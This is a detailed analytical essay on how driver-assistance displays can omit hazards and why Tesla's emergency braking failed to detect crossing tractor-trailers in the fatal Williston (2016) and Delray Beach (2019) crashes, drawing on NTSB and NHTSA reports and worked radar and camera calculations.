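Like the Model Y manual, Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2026), in the European edition for software version 2026.14, warns that "some vehicles may not be displayed". So Tesla tells owners that the picture may be incomplete. However, the warning mentions only vehicles, and its example is a car in the blind spot. It doesn't mention a missing pedestrian or a truck crossing ahead.

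In the Model S manual online in August 2026, Tesla warns under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that the system "may not always detect or appropriately react to pedestrians, cyclists and other road users", and it repeats the warning for animals. The system may also miss objects because of the angle, because something blocks a camera, or because no camera covers the area. Tesla lists debris and unprotected turns across high-speed traffic among the situations where the driver may have to intervene, and says the list covers only a fraction of the possible situations.

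Tesla also warns that Traffic-Aware Cruise Control "may not detect all objects". An owner who reads all of these pages learns that the car can miss things and that the screen can omit vehicles, but still has to infer that the screen looks the same when the car misses a pedestrian as when the sidewalk is empty.

The screen layout can also leave out objects. On the Model 3, the driver can widen the drawing by dragging it sideways, and Tesla says the wider view adds details such as road markings, stop lights, trash cans and poles. A trash can may therefore be missing because the driver chose the narrow view, even though the software detected it.

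At least one warning has remained through several generations of the display. CNNMoney's *The most dangerous thing about Autopilot is that it's called Autopilot* (2016) cited the manual of the time, which warned that Autopilot may not respond to a stopped vehicle when the car ahead moves over to go around it. Tesla still warns that cruise control may not brake in this situation, especially above 80 km/h. The warning doesn't show how often the system fails, and a company has legal reasons to keep a warning after the system improves. But the manual gives owners no basis for treating the enormous changes in the display over those ten years as a sign that the old limits are gone.

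### Sparser displays and camera views

The Mercedes-Benz icon shows only whether the system detects a lead vehicle. A larger picture of a car in the center of the instrument cluster shows the same thing, but the driver can replace it with other information. A separate steering-wheel icon is green while lane centering is steering and gray when road conditions make it inactive. In 2019, IIHS described the E-Class display as typical of other automakers' displays.

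The car icon shows nothing about the next lane, the sidewalk or the side road. It also cannot show that an object is unfamiliar. If the system treats a street sweeper as the lead vehicle, the icon turns green. Otherwise it stays gray.

Tesla has used two other methods alongside its main drawing, and they handle unfamiliar objects differently. One, described in the Model Y manual, draws colored lines from the image of the driver's car toward nearby objects. The lines are white for the farthest objects, then yellow and orange, and red for very close ones. A guard rail and another car produce the same kind of line, so the software doesn't have to identify an object before showing that something is there.

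The second method is live video. When the driver signals a lane change in a Model 3 with the Automatic Blind Spot Camera switched on, the touchscreen shows the view from that side of the car. If the software detects a vehicle in the blind spot, it adds a vertical red bar. If it misses a motorcycle, the bar does not appear, but the motorcycle is still in the video.

The table sets these designs side by side. Some entries for missed and unidentified objects are inferences from how each design works.

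| Design | What the driver gets | What is left out | An object the software cannot identify | An object the software misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class icon, 2017 | One car, green or gray | Everything except a lead vehicle | Gray, unless the system treats it as a lead vehicle | Gray icon |
| Tesla's colored lines | Direction and closeness of nearby objects | The type of object, and anything farther away | The same line as for any other object | No line |
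| Tesla's drawn display, 2022 to 2026 | Models of vehicles, people, cones, signs and more | Buildings and trees, among others (as of 2022) | The nearest known class, or a pile of debris | Empty road |
| Tesla's blind-spot camera | Live video, with a red bar for a detected vehicle | Anything outside that camera's view | Visible in the video | Visible in the video, but with no red bar |
| Tesla's Reality View, 2026 | Generated video of the whole street | Unknown | Something close to its real appearance, perhaps distorted | Probably realistic empty road |

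Only the blind-spot camera shows the driver an object that the system has missed. It covers one side of the car and works only while the turn signal is on. Tesla also warns drivers not to depend on it and tells them to check over their shoulder before changing lanes. Drivers could not watch live video from every direction and the road at the same time, which is a fair argument for a simplified drawing.

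How much an omission matters also depends on what the viewer is supposed to do. If a truck is missing from a robotaxi's screen, the passenger may be alarmed or may not notice, but has no duty to intervene. A Level 2 driver looking at the same picture has to watch for whatever the software misses and respond to it.

### Does detail suggest completeness?

A driver has little reason to expect a single green or gray icon to reveal a pedestrian, but may expect it of a display that draws trash cans, dogs and traffic cones. Such a display can still show a trash can at the curb and miss a truck across the road, because the software doesn't detect objects in order of size. A driver who sees the trash can on the screen could reasonably assume that the software would also detect something as large as a truck.

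We can use the formula for an empty patch of screen to see how much this mistake could matter. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a vehicle on a stretch of road is 1 in 1,000. If the software always misses that kind of vehicle, the true chance is still 1 in 1,000 when the screen is empty.

- A driver with a sparse display guesses that the software omits 1 vehicle in 20, and so puts the chance at about 1 in 20,000. That is too low by a factor of 20.
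- A driver with a detailed display, impressed by the trash cans, guesses 1 in 1,000, and so puts the chance at about 1 in a million. That is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Both drivers have the same car with the same blind spot, but the one with the more detailed display is far more mistaken about it. The hypothesis is that such a display makes drivers less likely to catch hazards the software misses, even when the software is no worse at detecting them.

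There are decent reasons to doubt it. A detailed display gives drivers more chances to see mistakes, and someone who has seen it draw a train as a row of flickering cars may trust the screen less afterwards. Drivers can also misread a sparse display by taking a gray icon to mean an empty lane. In real cars, more detail sometimes comes with better detection, as it did in beta 10.69.2, so a driver with a more detailed display may have fewer omissions to catch.

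To test how the amount of detail on the screen affects drivers' reactions to a hazard the display misses, an experiment would have to change only that detail and keep the hazard and the car's behavior the same. It would also have to record where drivers were looking, because a driver who brakes late may have believed the display or may have been watching it instead of the road. Comparing crash rates between a Mercedes-Benz and a Tesla would not isolate the effect of the display, because the cars also differ in their sensors, software and owners.

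## Why crossing trailers went undetected

At both Williston and Delray Beach, the car drove into the side of a tractor-trailer without warning the driver or braking. The trailer at Delray Beach was 53 feet (16 meters) long. Engineers of the time had designed emergency braking for a different kind of crash, and both the camera and the radar had particular trouble with trailers seen from the side.

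### Braking built for rear-end crashes

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation of Tesla after the Williston crash, traces the design to a project that began in 2007. An NHTSA-sponsored partnership of carmakers set out to develop tests for automatic emergency braking. By 2011 the partnership had shown that radar, cameras, or both together could prevent rear-end crashes or make them less severe.

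The partnership also tested the systems in crossing-path collisions, in which another vehicle moves across the car's path. No system responded reliably at any setting. The target was in view only briefly, and the software usually recognized it very late or not at all. The project's engineers also found it hard to predict how such crashes would develop and to brake for them without braking unnecessarily at other times.

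Predicting a collision with a crossing vehicle is difficult. Suppose a car is traveling at 69 mph (31 m/s) and a vehicle 100 meters ahead is crossing at 11 mph (4.9 m/s), with its front bumper 3 meters short of the car's center line. The car will arrive in 3.2 seconds. A hatchback 4.5 meters long will be out of the way in about 1.7 seconds, so braking hard for it would be a false alarm. A truck as long as the one at Delray Beach (about 21 meters) needs about 5 seconds, so the car will hit it. To tell the two cases apart at that distance, the software has to estimate the vehicle's length and predict that it will keep moving, whereas for a lead vehicle it mostly needs the distance and the closing speed.

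Rear-end crashes then became the standard case. NHTSA's tests of forward collision warning used a lead vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make emergency braking standard on nearly all new US cars by September 2022. This was predicted to reduce rear-end crashes by 40%.

After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers whether the technology had advanced since 2011. None said that emergency braking in its products through model year 2016 was designed to brake for crossing-path collisions. Companies facing possible lawsuits have a reason to describe a failure as outside the design, but NHTSA's own track tests of a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 were consistent with their answers. Both cars avoided most of the rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle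 that crossed or turned across its path.

NHTSA concluded that braking for a crossing truck was outside the system's expected performance. It found no defect, but added that closing the investigation did not mean none existed. The survey and the tests are good evidence that Tesla's braking was typical of the industry in 2016, but they don't show that drivers knew about the limit. NHTSA noted that BMW told owners in its manual that its cruise control would not slow for cross traffic, while Tesla's manual was less specific.

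### Tesla and Mobileye give different reasons

In its first public account, a June 2016 statement reproduced by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla said that Autopilot and the driver had both missed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Tesla also mentioned the trailer's high ride height, which let the car pass underneath. Tesla could not know what the driver noticed, since the car's data showed only that he did not brake or steer.

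Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the camera's processing chip, gave a different reason. In a statement quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, it said that makers had designed current emergency braking for rear-end crashes, not for "a laterally crossing vehicle". Mobileye planned to add detection in 2018 for vehicles turning across the car's path.

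Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and that Mobileye's chip was one of dozens of components. It said that since January 2016 the car had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the visible road surface ahead, provided the radar gave a consistent signal. According to Tesla, the car did not brake at Williston because the trailer's side was high and white and its radar signature was much like that of an overhead sign.

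Mobileye and Tesla ended their partnership in 2016. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" (Fortune, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, 2016). Both companies had a commercial interest in the explanation they gave.

Official findings support parts of both accounts. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not identify it. But the NTSB also described a braking function, active with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, that could respond to an object the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle. NHTSA noted that the system was meant to avoid stationary objects in the car's path, and a trailer across the lane is in that path whichever way it is moving. The system's design for rear-end collisions therefore explains why the car did not treat the truck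 as a vehicle to brake for, but it doesn't fully explain why the more general function did not respond. That function needed both the camera and the radar to detect the object.

### What the camera had to recognize

According to NHTSA, Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip used a large set of images of the rears of vehicles to identify targets. The rear of a car or truck is fairly regular in shape, roughly as wide as its lane allows, with a lamp on each side and wheels near the ground. The side of a trailer is a long blank rectangle with its wheels bunched toward one end. NHTSA wrote that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in the chip's dataset, and that unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification.

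The general braking function did not need to recognize a truck, only something that interrupted the road surface. Here the trailer's height was a problem. At Delray Beach, the trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 meters) above the road. A camera near the top of a car's windshield might be at 1.3 meters, slightly above that edge, so it could look under the trailer and see the road continuing on the other side. By similar triangles, if the trailer is at distance *d*, the camera can see the road beneath it out to

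*d* × 1.3 / (1.3 − 1.1) = 6.5*d*.

With the trailer 50 meters away, the road would appear unbroken for more than 300 meters, except where the wheels, the tractor or a shadow interrupted it. This is only a plausible reading of Tesla's remark about the trailer's high side, because the camera height is assumed and Tesla has not published how its software judged the ground plane.

The evidence for low contrast is weaker. A driver who had been following the truck told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem, and the agency noted that the sun was high in the sky and behind the Tesla. This rules out the sun dazzling the camera, but not Tesla's explanation. Sunlight from behind the car would have lit up the side of the trailer facing it, and a bright white panel can blend into a bright sky without glare. The camera images could have settled the question, but those that investigators recovered from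 the car were from an unrelated earlier event.

The Delray Beach crash is a reason to doubt that contrast was the main cause. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, it happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise and just before civil twilight began, so the sky was not bright. The trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge, and its amber side lights were clearly visible when investigators later inspected it. Darkness causes other problems for cameras, but this second failure shows that a trailer can go undetected even when it is not white against a bright sky.

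### Why a crossing truck looks stationary to radar

Radar measures distance from the time a reflected radio wave takes to return. It measures speed from the change in the wave's frequency, known as the Doppler effect. This change depends only on how fast the object is moving toward or away from the sensor, so movement across the line of sight does not affect it.

A moving car is closing on everything ahead of it, including the scenery. The software therefore subtracts the car's own speed to find how fast each object is moving over the ground. For a truck that crosses at right angles to the road at speed *v*, the part of that motion along the line of sight is

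*v* sin *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the line to the truck. If the reflecting part of the truck is 100 meters ahead and 3 meters to the side, sin *θ* is about 0.03. At 11 mph, the NTSB's estimate for the truck at Delray Beach, the result is 4.9 × 0.03, or about 0.15 m/s. That is less than half a mile an hour. For the part of the trailer directly in front of the car, *θ* is zero and so is the measured speed.

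The table compares this value with other objects 100 meters away, as seen from a car traveling at 69 mph.

| Object 100 meters ahead | Apparent speed over the ground, along the line of sight |
| --- | --- |
| Car driving away at 55 mph | 24.6 m/s |
| Truck driving away at 11 mph | 4.9 m/s |
| Truck crossing at 11 mph, 3 meters to the side | 0.15 m/s |
| Overhead sign, 5 meters above the radar | 0.04 m/s |
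| Parked car in the lane | 0 m/s |

The sign's value is not quite zero because the car is heading slightly below it and so closes on it at slightly less than the car's full speed. The crossing truck's value differs from the sign's by only about 0.1 m/s. A half-percent error in the car's measurement of its own speed would be about 0.15 m/s, enough to hide the difference. If the truck were driving down the lane at the same speed, it would be easy to tell from a sign.

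Radar can also measure the direction to an object, so the software could in principle detect the truck's sideways movement. At 100 meters, the direction to a truck crossing at 4.9 m/s changes by about 2.8 degrees in a second. To measure that change, the software would have to follow one reflecting point for the full second. But a trailer has many such points, and as it crosses, the strongest echo may jump from a wheel to a corner to a side rail. NHTSA noted that the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, which suggests that sideways movement had little effect on the software's decisions.

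Makers had good reason to discount radar returns from stationary objects. A highway is full of such objects, including metal signs, bridges and guard rails, and almost none are in the car's way. Tesla wrote in a 2016 blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot*, that metal looks like a mirror to radar and that a dish-shaped surface can amplify the signal. A discarded soda can with its concave bottom toward the car may therefore look like a large obstacle.

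Even a low error rate would cause frequent unnecessary braking. NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 Teslas. If each one passed ten overhead signs or bridges a day, and the software mistook 1 in 10,000 of them for an obstacle, about 44 cars a day would brake hard on an open highway with traffic behind them. The encounter and error rates are invented, but they show why engineers wanted more than a radar echo before letting a car brake by itself. Cars encounter crossing trailers much less often than bridges, so a rule that ignores stationary radar returns will look excellent in almost all testing.

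### The cost of requiring agreement

The extra evidence came from the camera. Tesla's emergency braking used sensor fusion and braked only when the camera and the radar agreed. In the earlier example, if two sensors each independently detect 90% of hazards, they agree on only 81%, so requiring agreement raises the share of missed hazards from 10% to 19%.

Requiring both sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and the errors are independent, both do so in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The maker could consider a 100-fold reduction in false braking worth 9 more missed hazards in every 100, particularly when a driver is supposed to be watching the road and can brake for whatever the system misses.

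Real errors are not independent, and this affects missed hazards and false alarms differently. If two sensors each detect 90% of hazards, the share both detect must be between 80% and 90%, so it depends little on whether their misses are independent. The rate of false alarms shared by both sensors can be anywhere from zero to 1%. A bridge that looks like an obstacle to the radar may cast a shadow that looks like one to the camera, and if such errors coincide often enough, the hundredfold improvement could disappear.

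The averages also don't show how rarely a system might detect crossing trailers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the camera detects 30% of them, because its training images mostly show rears, and the radar accepts 20% as obstacles, because they look stationary. If those chances are independent, the two sensors agree on an obstacle for only 6% of crossing trailers. Even if they are not independent, the sensors can agree on at most 20%, the radar's rate. The system could still reach 81% overall, because most hazards in a test are the backs of cars.

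The Delray Beach crash fits this pattern. Tesla told the NTSB that the car's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as it crossed, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. The word "consistently" suggests that the camera picked up the truck in some frames. A brief detection is not much use if the software needs a steady track and no radar data matches it. Tesla added that the braking was not designed for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds, so even a match might not have been enough.

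This requirement applied to braking. A display can use a looser rule and draw an object that only the camera has detected, so the missing match does not by itself establish what was on the screen.

### The 2016 radar update

In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla announced that it would reduce its dependence on the camera. Radar had been a supplementary sensor, but Electrek reported that version 8.0 of the software would make it the primary one and process its data separately from the camera images. Tesla wrote that the car would be able to brake based on radar data "even if the camera doesn't notice the object ahead".

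That meant giving up the cross-check that had kept false alarms down, so Tesla needed other ways to recognize harmless echoes:

- The new software extracted six times as many radar objects from the same hardware, with more information about each.
- It combined radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, into a 3D picture. By comparing several snapshots with the car's speed and expected path, it could judge whether an object was real and how likely a collision was.
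- Tesla's cars would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and note whether drivers braked for them. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of places where a strong echo was known to be harmless.

Tesla called the overhead sign the hardest part. When a sign stands on a rise, or the road dips under a bridge, the structure can appear to be in the car's path. Map data and GPS height readings are not accurate enough to show whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. A 2% difference in slope shifts an object's apparent height by 2 meters at a distance of 100 meters, so a sign 5 meters up would seem to hang at 3 meters, level with the side of a trailer. The Register's *Tesla to stop killing drivers* (2016) connected Tesla's explanation with the high ride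 height that the company had mentioned in June.

The whitelist addresses false alarms at known places, but it doesn't help the radar distinguish a truck from a sign at a place no Tesla has passed before. Tesla planned to start with mild braking once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, and to increase it to full force as the system became about 99.99% certain of a collision.

Musk told reporters that the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and brake for it, according to Fortune (2016). According to IndustryWeek, he also said the update would "very likely" have saved the Williston driver because the system would have identified a large metal object across the road.

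The Delray Beach crash tested that claim some 30 months after the announcement, when a newer Tesla drove under another large metal object across the road. The crash shows that Tesla had not solved the general problem. It doesn't prove Musk wrong about Williston, since the 2018 Model 3 had different hardware and software from the 2015 Model S.

Tesla's statements about radar braking conflict, and the conflict is unexplained. In 2016 Tesla wrote that radar could trigger braking without the camera. After the Delray Beach crash, it told the NTSB that emergency braking required both sensors to agree. One guess is that radar-only braking never carried over to the newer hardware. Another is that false alarms never became rare enough for Tesla to use it at full strength.

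Testimony from Tesla's engineers suggests that crossing traffic was not a priority in those years. Several of them said that between the two crashes Tesla made no changes to its driver assistance to account for crossing traffic, Bloomberg (2023) reported. One engineer, Chris Payne, said in 2021 that Tesla knew cross traffic was possible but that Autopilot "at the time was not designed to detect that" (Silicon UK, *Tesla Faces Engineer Claims In Autopilot Fatal Crash Case*). This testimony does not strictly contradict Musk's claim, because the radar update could still have helped with a crossing truck as one large object among many.

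The lawyer for the Delray Beach driver's family argued that Tesla had let the same defect kill a second driver. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal sided with Tesla on punitive damages in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025). As quoted by EVMagz, the court called Autopilot's features "state-of-the-art" and said Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology "that did not exist". NHTSA's survey supports that description for 2016. It is less clear whether the description still held in 2019, because the survey stopped at model year 2016 and Mobileye had announced turn-across-path detection for 2018, although the announcement doesn't prove that a working product existed. Even if no car could reliably detect a crossing truck, Tesla could have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads where trucks cross.

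### What has changed since

In 2021, Tesla began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, relying on cameras alone. These cars no longer require camera and radar to agree, and they avoid the difficulty of measuring sideways movement by the Doppler effect. A camera detects this movement well because a crossing truck also moves across the image. But the camera must now estimate the truck's distance from its appearance, and there is no radar to detect what the camera misses.

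Tesla's 2022 occupancy network could respond to objects it could not classify, an appropriate remedy for a detector built around the rears of vehicles. That year Tesla also claimed a 26% cut in missed detections of distant crossing vehicles, which shows that its engineers were working on crossing traffic directly but that the software still missed some of it. In 2026, Tesla's manual still warned about turns across fast traffic.

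Safety testers now also measure crossing-path braking. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, added a test in 2020 in which the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and another in 2023 in which a vehicle crosses straight ahead. A maker that wants a top rating now has a reason to work on these crashes that it lacked in 2016. But the target in both tests is a dummy passenger car, which is low, short and solid down to the road, so a good score is only weak evidence of how a car will respond to a 16-meter trailer with open space beneath it.

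## The Williston and Delray Beach crashes

The NTSB reports on these two crashes give each car's speed, the driver's last actions and when he switched on the driver assistance. They do not record which vehicles the car's screen was showing, but their timings are detailed enough to estimate how long an empty lane on the screen would have been correct before each crash, and how long it would have been wrong.

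### Williston, May 2016

On Saturday, May 7, 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a 2015 Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A, on his way from one job to the next. The highway has two lanes each way, a wide median and intersections where traffic can cross. At 4:36 p.m. a westbound truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes toward a side road. The Tesla hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath, losing its roof. It traveled about 910 feet (277 meters) after the impact, going through two wire fences and breaking a utility pole before it stopped.

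Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables from the car's memory. Investigators had no tool of their own for reading the data and had to rely on Tesla's software. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) is a separate reconstruction of the same crash by investigators who measured the site. The table combines the two reports.

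| Time before impact | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 min 8 s | Cruise control detects a lead vehicle, which is pulling away | Car's data |
| 1 min 51 s | The driver raises the set speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action | Car's data |
| About 1 min 35 s | Cruise control stops detecting the lead vehicle and detects no other | Car's data |
| 10.4 s | The two drivers could have seen each other from about this point | Calculated from the road's profile |
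| 9.7 s | Demand on the motors begins to fall as the Tesla heads downhill | Car's data |
| About 6.3 s | The truck starts to cross from the median | Estimate |
| About 2.5 s | The truck's front bumper crosses the Tesla's path | Estimate |
| 0 | Impact at 74 mph, with no warning and no braking | Car's data |

The lead vehicle probably disappeared from the data because it pulled ahead of the Tesla and out of sensor range. NHTSA calculated that it was traveling about 11 mph faster than the Tesla, and the report gives the sensors' range as about 671 feet (205 meters). NHTSA places the disappearance at 1 minute 38 seconds before impact, three seconds earlier than the NTSB does, but the difference does not affect this explanation.

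The truck's timing is less certain, because its own record of the crash was lost when someone moved it the next day. NHTSA's investigators assumed that it had stopped in the median and then accelerated at 3.54 feet per second squared, a typical rate for a loaded truck. By the time of the crash it had covered about 72 feet. The Tesla hit it about 45 feet behind its front bumper, so the bumper must have crossed the Tesla's path when the truck had covered only 27 feet. At that acceleration, 27 feet takes

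√(2 × 27 / 3.54) = 3.9 seconds,

and 72 feet takes 6.4 seconds. The truck was therefore across the Tesla's path for about 2.5 seconds before the impact. A witness driving behind the truck couldn't tell whether it had stopped or was moving very slowly. If it was already rolling, the interval was probably a little shorter.

The 10.4 seconds comes from the NTSB, which calculated a clear view of 1,132 feet (345 meters) across the crest of a hill. NHTSA's investigators tested the view with a rented sedan and truck. With the truck waiting in the median, the sedan's driver began to see it from 1,450 feet away (13.4 seconds at the Tesla's speed) and could see all of it from 961 feet (8.9 seconds). Each of these times is long enough to notice a truck. For the first few seconds, though, the Tesla driver would have seen a truck waiting to turn, which is ordinary on such a road and became an obvious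 danger only when the truck moved.

The Tesla recorded no action by its driver. Over the last ten seconds, its speed stayed between 73.9 and 74.1 mph, and the steering wheel never turned more than a degree from straight ahead. The data also disproved another motorist's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her about a mile before the crash while she was driving at 85 mph.

The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. He refused to speak to the NTSB. He first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the Tesla before the crash, but in a second interview he said he had seen it come over the crest and thought he had time to finish the turn. The witness behind the truck said the Tesla came over the crest before the truck began to turn, and that he had thought the car would need to slow down. A blood test showed that the truck driver had used marijuana, but the NTSB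 could not determine whether it had impaired him.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on Friday, March 1, 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US 441, a road he took to work every day. It was not yet light. A truck leaving a farm on his right slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then pulled across the southbound lanes at about 11 mph to turn left. The Tesla hit the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone. The car passed under the trailer and coasted for about 1,680 feet (512 meters).

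This crash is much better documented. Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight of the car's cameras. The farm's security cameras also filmed the truck. The distances in the table assume a steady 69 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance from the impact | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.3 s | 1,240 feet | The driver switches on cruise control at 69 mph |
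| 9.9 s | 1,000 feet | He switches on Autosteer, so Autopilot is now active |
| 7.7 s | 780 feet | From here on, the car detects no turning force on the wheel |
| About 4 s | 400 feet | Another car, in the left lane, passes in front of the truck, which then starts across |
| About 2.6 s | 260 feet | The truck's front bumper crosses the Tesla's path (estimate) |
| 0 | 0 feet | Impact at 69 mph, with no warning and no braking |

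The estimate uses the same method as the one for Williston. The truck was 68.4 feet long, including its 53-foot trailer, so the middle of the trailer was about 42 feet behind the front bumper. At 11 mph, or 16 feet per second, the truck would take 2.6 seconds to travel that distance.

The car gave the driver no reminder to put his hands back on the wheel. At that speed, the first reminder came after about 25 seconds without detected force on the wheel, and Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds before the crash.

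The truck driver told investigators that he had seen two southbound vehicles and thought the one in the right lane had flickered its lights to let him go. The Tesla was in the right lane, but its headlights had stayed on low beam for at least 45 seconds before the crash, so the signal, if there was one, did not come from the Tesla's driver. The truck driver also said that it was hard to judge the speed of the approaching vehicles in the dark.

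### What the screens probably showed

The 2015 Model S had its driver-assist display on the instrument panel. During the trip, the panel showed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times the car then sounded a chime. The data contain no forward collision warning or emergency braking, so the red car icon and "Emergency Braking in Progress" message that accompany them almost certainly did not appear. An appendix to the NTSB report describes those warnings and the blue steering-wheel icon, but not which vehicles the panel drew that day.

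There is good evidence that the truck was missing from the panel, but it is indirect. According to a picture caption in the closing report of NHTSA's defect investigation, the panel shows lane lines, other vehicles and nearby objects as the system perceives them. The NTSB stated that the system had not detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

The evidence is limited because the record covers so little. The variables that the NTSB names include the distance to a lead vehicle, but the agency does not mention a list of every object the camera detected. A detection too brief or too uncertain to count as a lead vehicle could have appeared on the panel without being recorded. Still, by far the most likely explanation is that the panel did not show the truck.

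At Delray Beach the picture is harder to infer, because Tesla's statement to the NTSB suggests that the camera detected the truck intermittently. The Model 3 has its drawing on the central touchscreen, and intermittent detection is compatible with at least three versions of it:

- The touchscreen drew nothing, because the software never had enough detections in a row to confirm a track.
- A truck appeared late, or flickered on and off, as the software found it and lost it again.
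- Something appeared in the wrong place or as the wrong kind of vehicle.

Even in the most favorable version, the truck would have been on the screen for only about two seconds, appearing when the Tesla was roughly 200 feet (60 meters) away. This assumes that the software started tracking when the truck's front bumper reached the Tesla's path and needed half a second to confirm the track, like the nighttime highway tracker described earlier. The software could have started earlier, as the truck approached from the side, but Tesla's statement gives no times for the software's detections.

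Tesla could in principle have narrowed this down. It had the video and presumably the version of the software the car was running, so it could have run the video through the software and looked at what it drew. That would be a reconstruction, and small differences in timing might change whether a borderline drawing appeared. The NTSB report does not mention any such test.

Even this is impossible for Williston, because investigators recovered no camera images of the crash. The supporting files could hold more about the panel. They include reports on vehicle and human performance, interviews and photographs, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers. The NTSB does not refer to a record of the drawing in its published findings on either crash.

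Future crashes could leave the same gap. After Williston, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that cars with automated controls should record, including whether the driver or the car was in control and how often and for how long each control action occurred (recommendation H-17-37). A recorder could meet that description without saving what the driver's display showed.

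### Right for a minute and a half, then wrong for seconds

If the Williston car's panel drew a vehicle ahead whenever cruise control detected one, and an empty lane otherwise, it would have shown an empty lane for the last 95 seconds before the crash. That display would have been right for about the first 92 seconds, when, as far as anyone knows, no vehicle was in the lane within range. Then the front of the truck crossed the Tesla's path, and the display would have been wrong for about two and a half seconds.

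Nothing on the panel would have changed at that moment. The drawing of the lane was correct for 97% of the last 95 seconds, and a driver who checked it against the road every ten seconds would have found it accurate about nine times in a row. That record is not reassuring, because the drawing was wrong in the final seconds before the crash. If we count the truck from the moment it left the median, the drawing was wrong for about six seconds, which makes little difference.

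The rest of the trip would also have given the driver reason to trust the panel. According to the NTSB, cruise control detected a lead vehicle seven times during the drive. If the panel drew each of them, he had seven examples of it working, all with vehicles traveling in his direction. He had no comparable evidence about how it handled a vehicle crossing his path.

His last recorded action, raising the set speed to 74 mph, fits the same pattern. The set speed appears on the instrument panel, so he may well have glanced there as he changed it. Cruise control was still detecting the faster vehicle ahead then, so if he did look, he probably saw a correct display. The display's next change, when that vehicle drove out of range, was also correct.

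The Delray Beach crash does not fit as well. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash, and the truck was in his path for the last 2.6 seconds, so the lane was clear for less than ten seconds while any assistance was on. That was hardly long enough for him to come to trust the car. He had owned it since December and knew the road well, so if he trusted the car too much, he had probably learned to do so on earlier drives.

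The touchscreen may also have shown the other car, which passed the truck about four seconds before the crash, in the lane to the Tesla's left. The NTSB does not say whether the Tesla detected this car. If it did, the display would have shown the car correctly in its lane and empty road in the Tesla's own lane. Seeing the car in the right place could have made the driver more likely to believe that the road ahead was empty.

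### Whether the drivers were looking

No available evidence shows that either driver relied on the display or looked at it in the last seconds before the crash. All eight cameras that the NTSB lists on the Model 3 pointed outward. The Williston report doesn't describe any recording of the driver either.

The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation in both crashes, which is broader than reliance on the display. A driver may expect the car to brake for anything in the way and never look at the screen. He may see an empty lane on the screen and take it as confirmation that the road is clear. Or he may be thinking about work. In all three cases he fails to brake, so the lack of braking doesn't show which one happened.

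The evidence that the Williston driver relied too heavily on the car is fairly strong. The car went as long as nearly six minutes without detecting his hands on the wheel, and over the whole trip it detected them for about 1% of the time that Autopilot was on. It is unknown what he was doing instead. News reports after the crash said that he had been watching a film. NHTSA's investigators found a laptop in the car and a laptop mount on the frame of the front passenger seat, but no portable DVD player or discs. They thought the laptop had probably been in the mount, but it was too badly damaged for them to tell whether it had been in use. His phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that he had not been attentive to driving, but it could not determine why.

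The evidence that the driver had disengaged from driving is weaker at Delray Beach. He was not on his phone, and his wife described him as vigilant when she had ridden with him on Autopilot. The NTSB inferred disengagement, "likely due to overreliance on the Autopilot system," from the 7.7 seconds in which the car detected no force on the wheel. Yet after Williston it had found that force on the wheel is a poor guide to attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without watching the road. A driver may also watch the road closely with his hands off the wheel, particularly in the first few seconds after switching on a system that steers.

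The stronger evidence is that the Delray Beach driver neither braked nor steered. The truck is visible in the forward camera's video, and the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to take evasive action, though it cautioned that the camera's images do not exactly match what a person would have seen. He had much less warning than the Williston driver, because the truck started across the road only about four seconds before the impact, and it was dark.

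### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation, so that he did not react to the truck. It also cited Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

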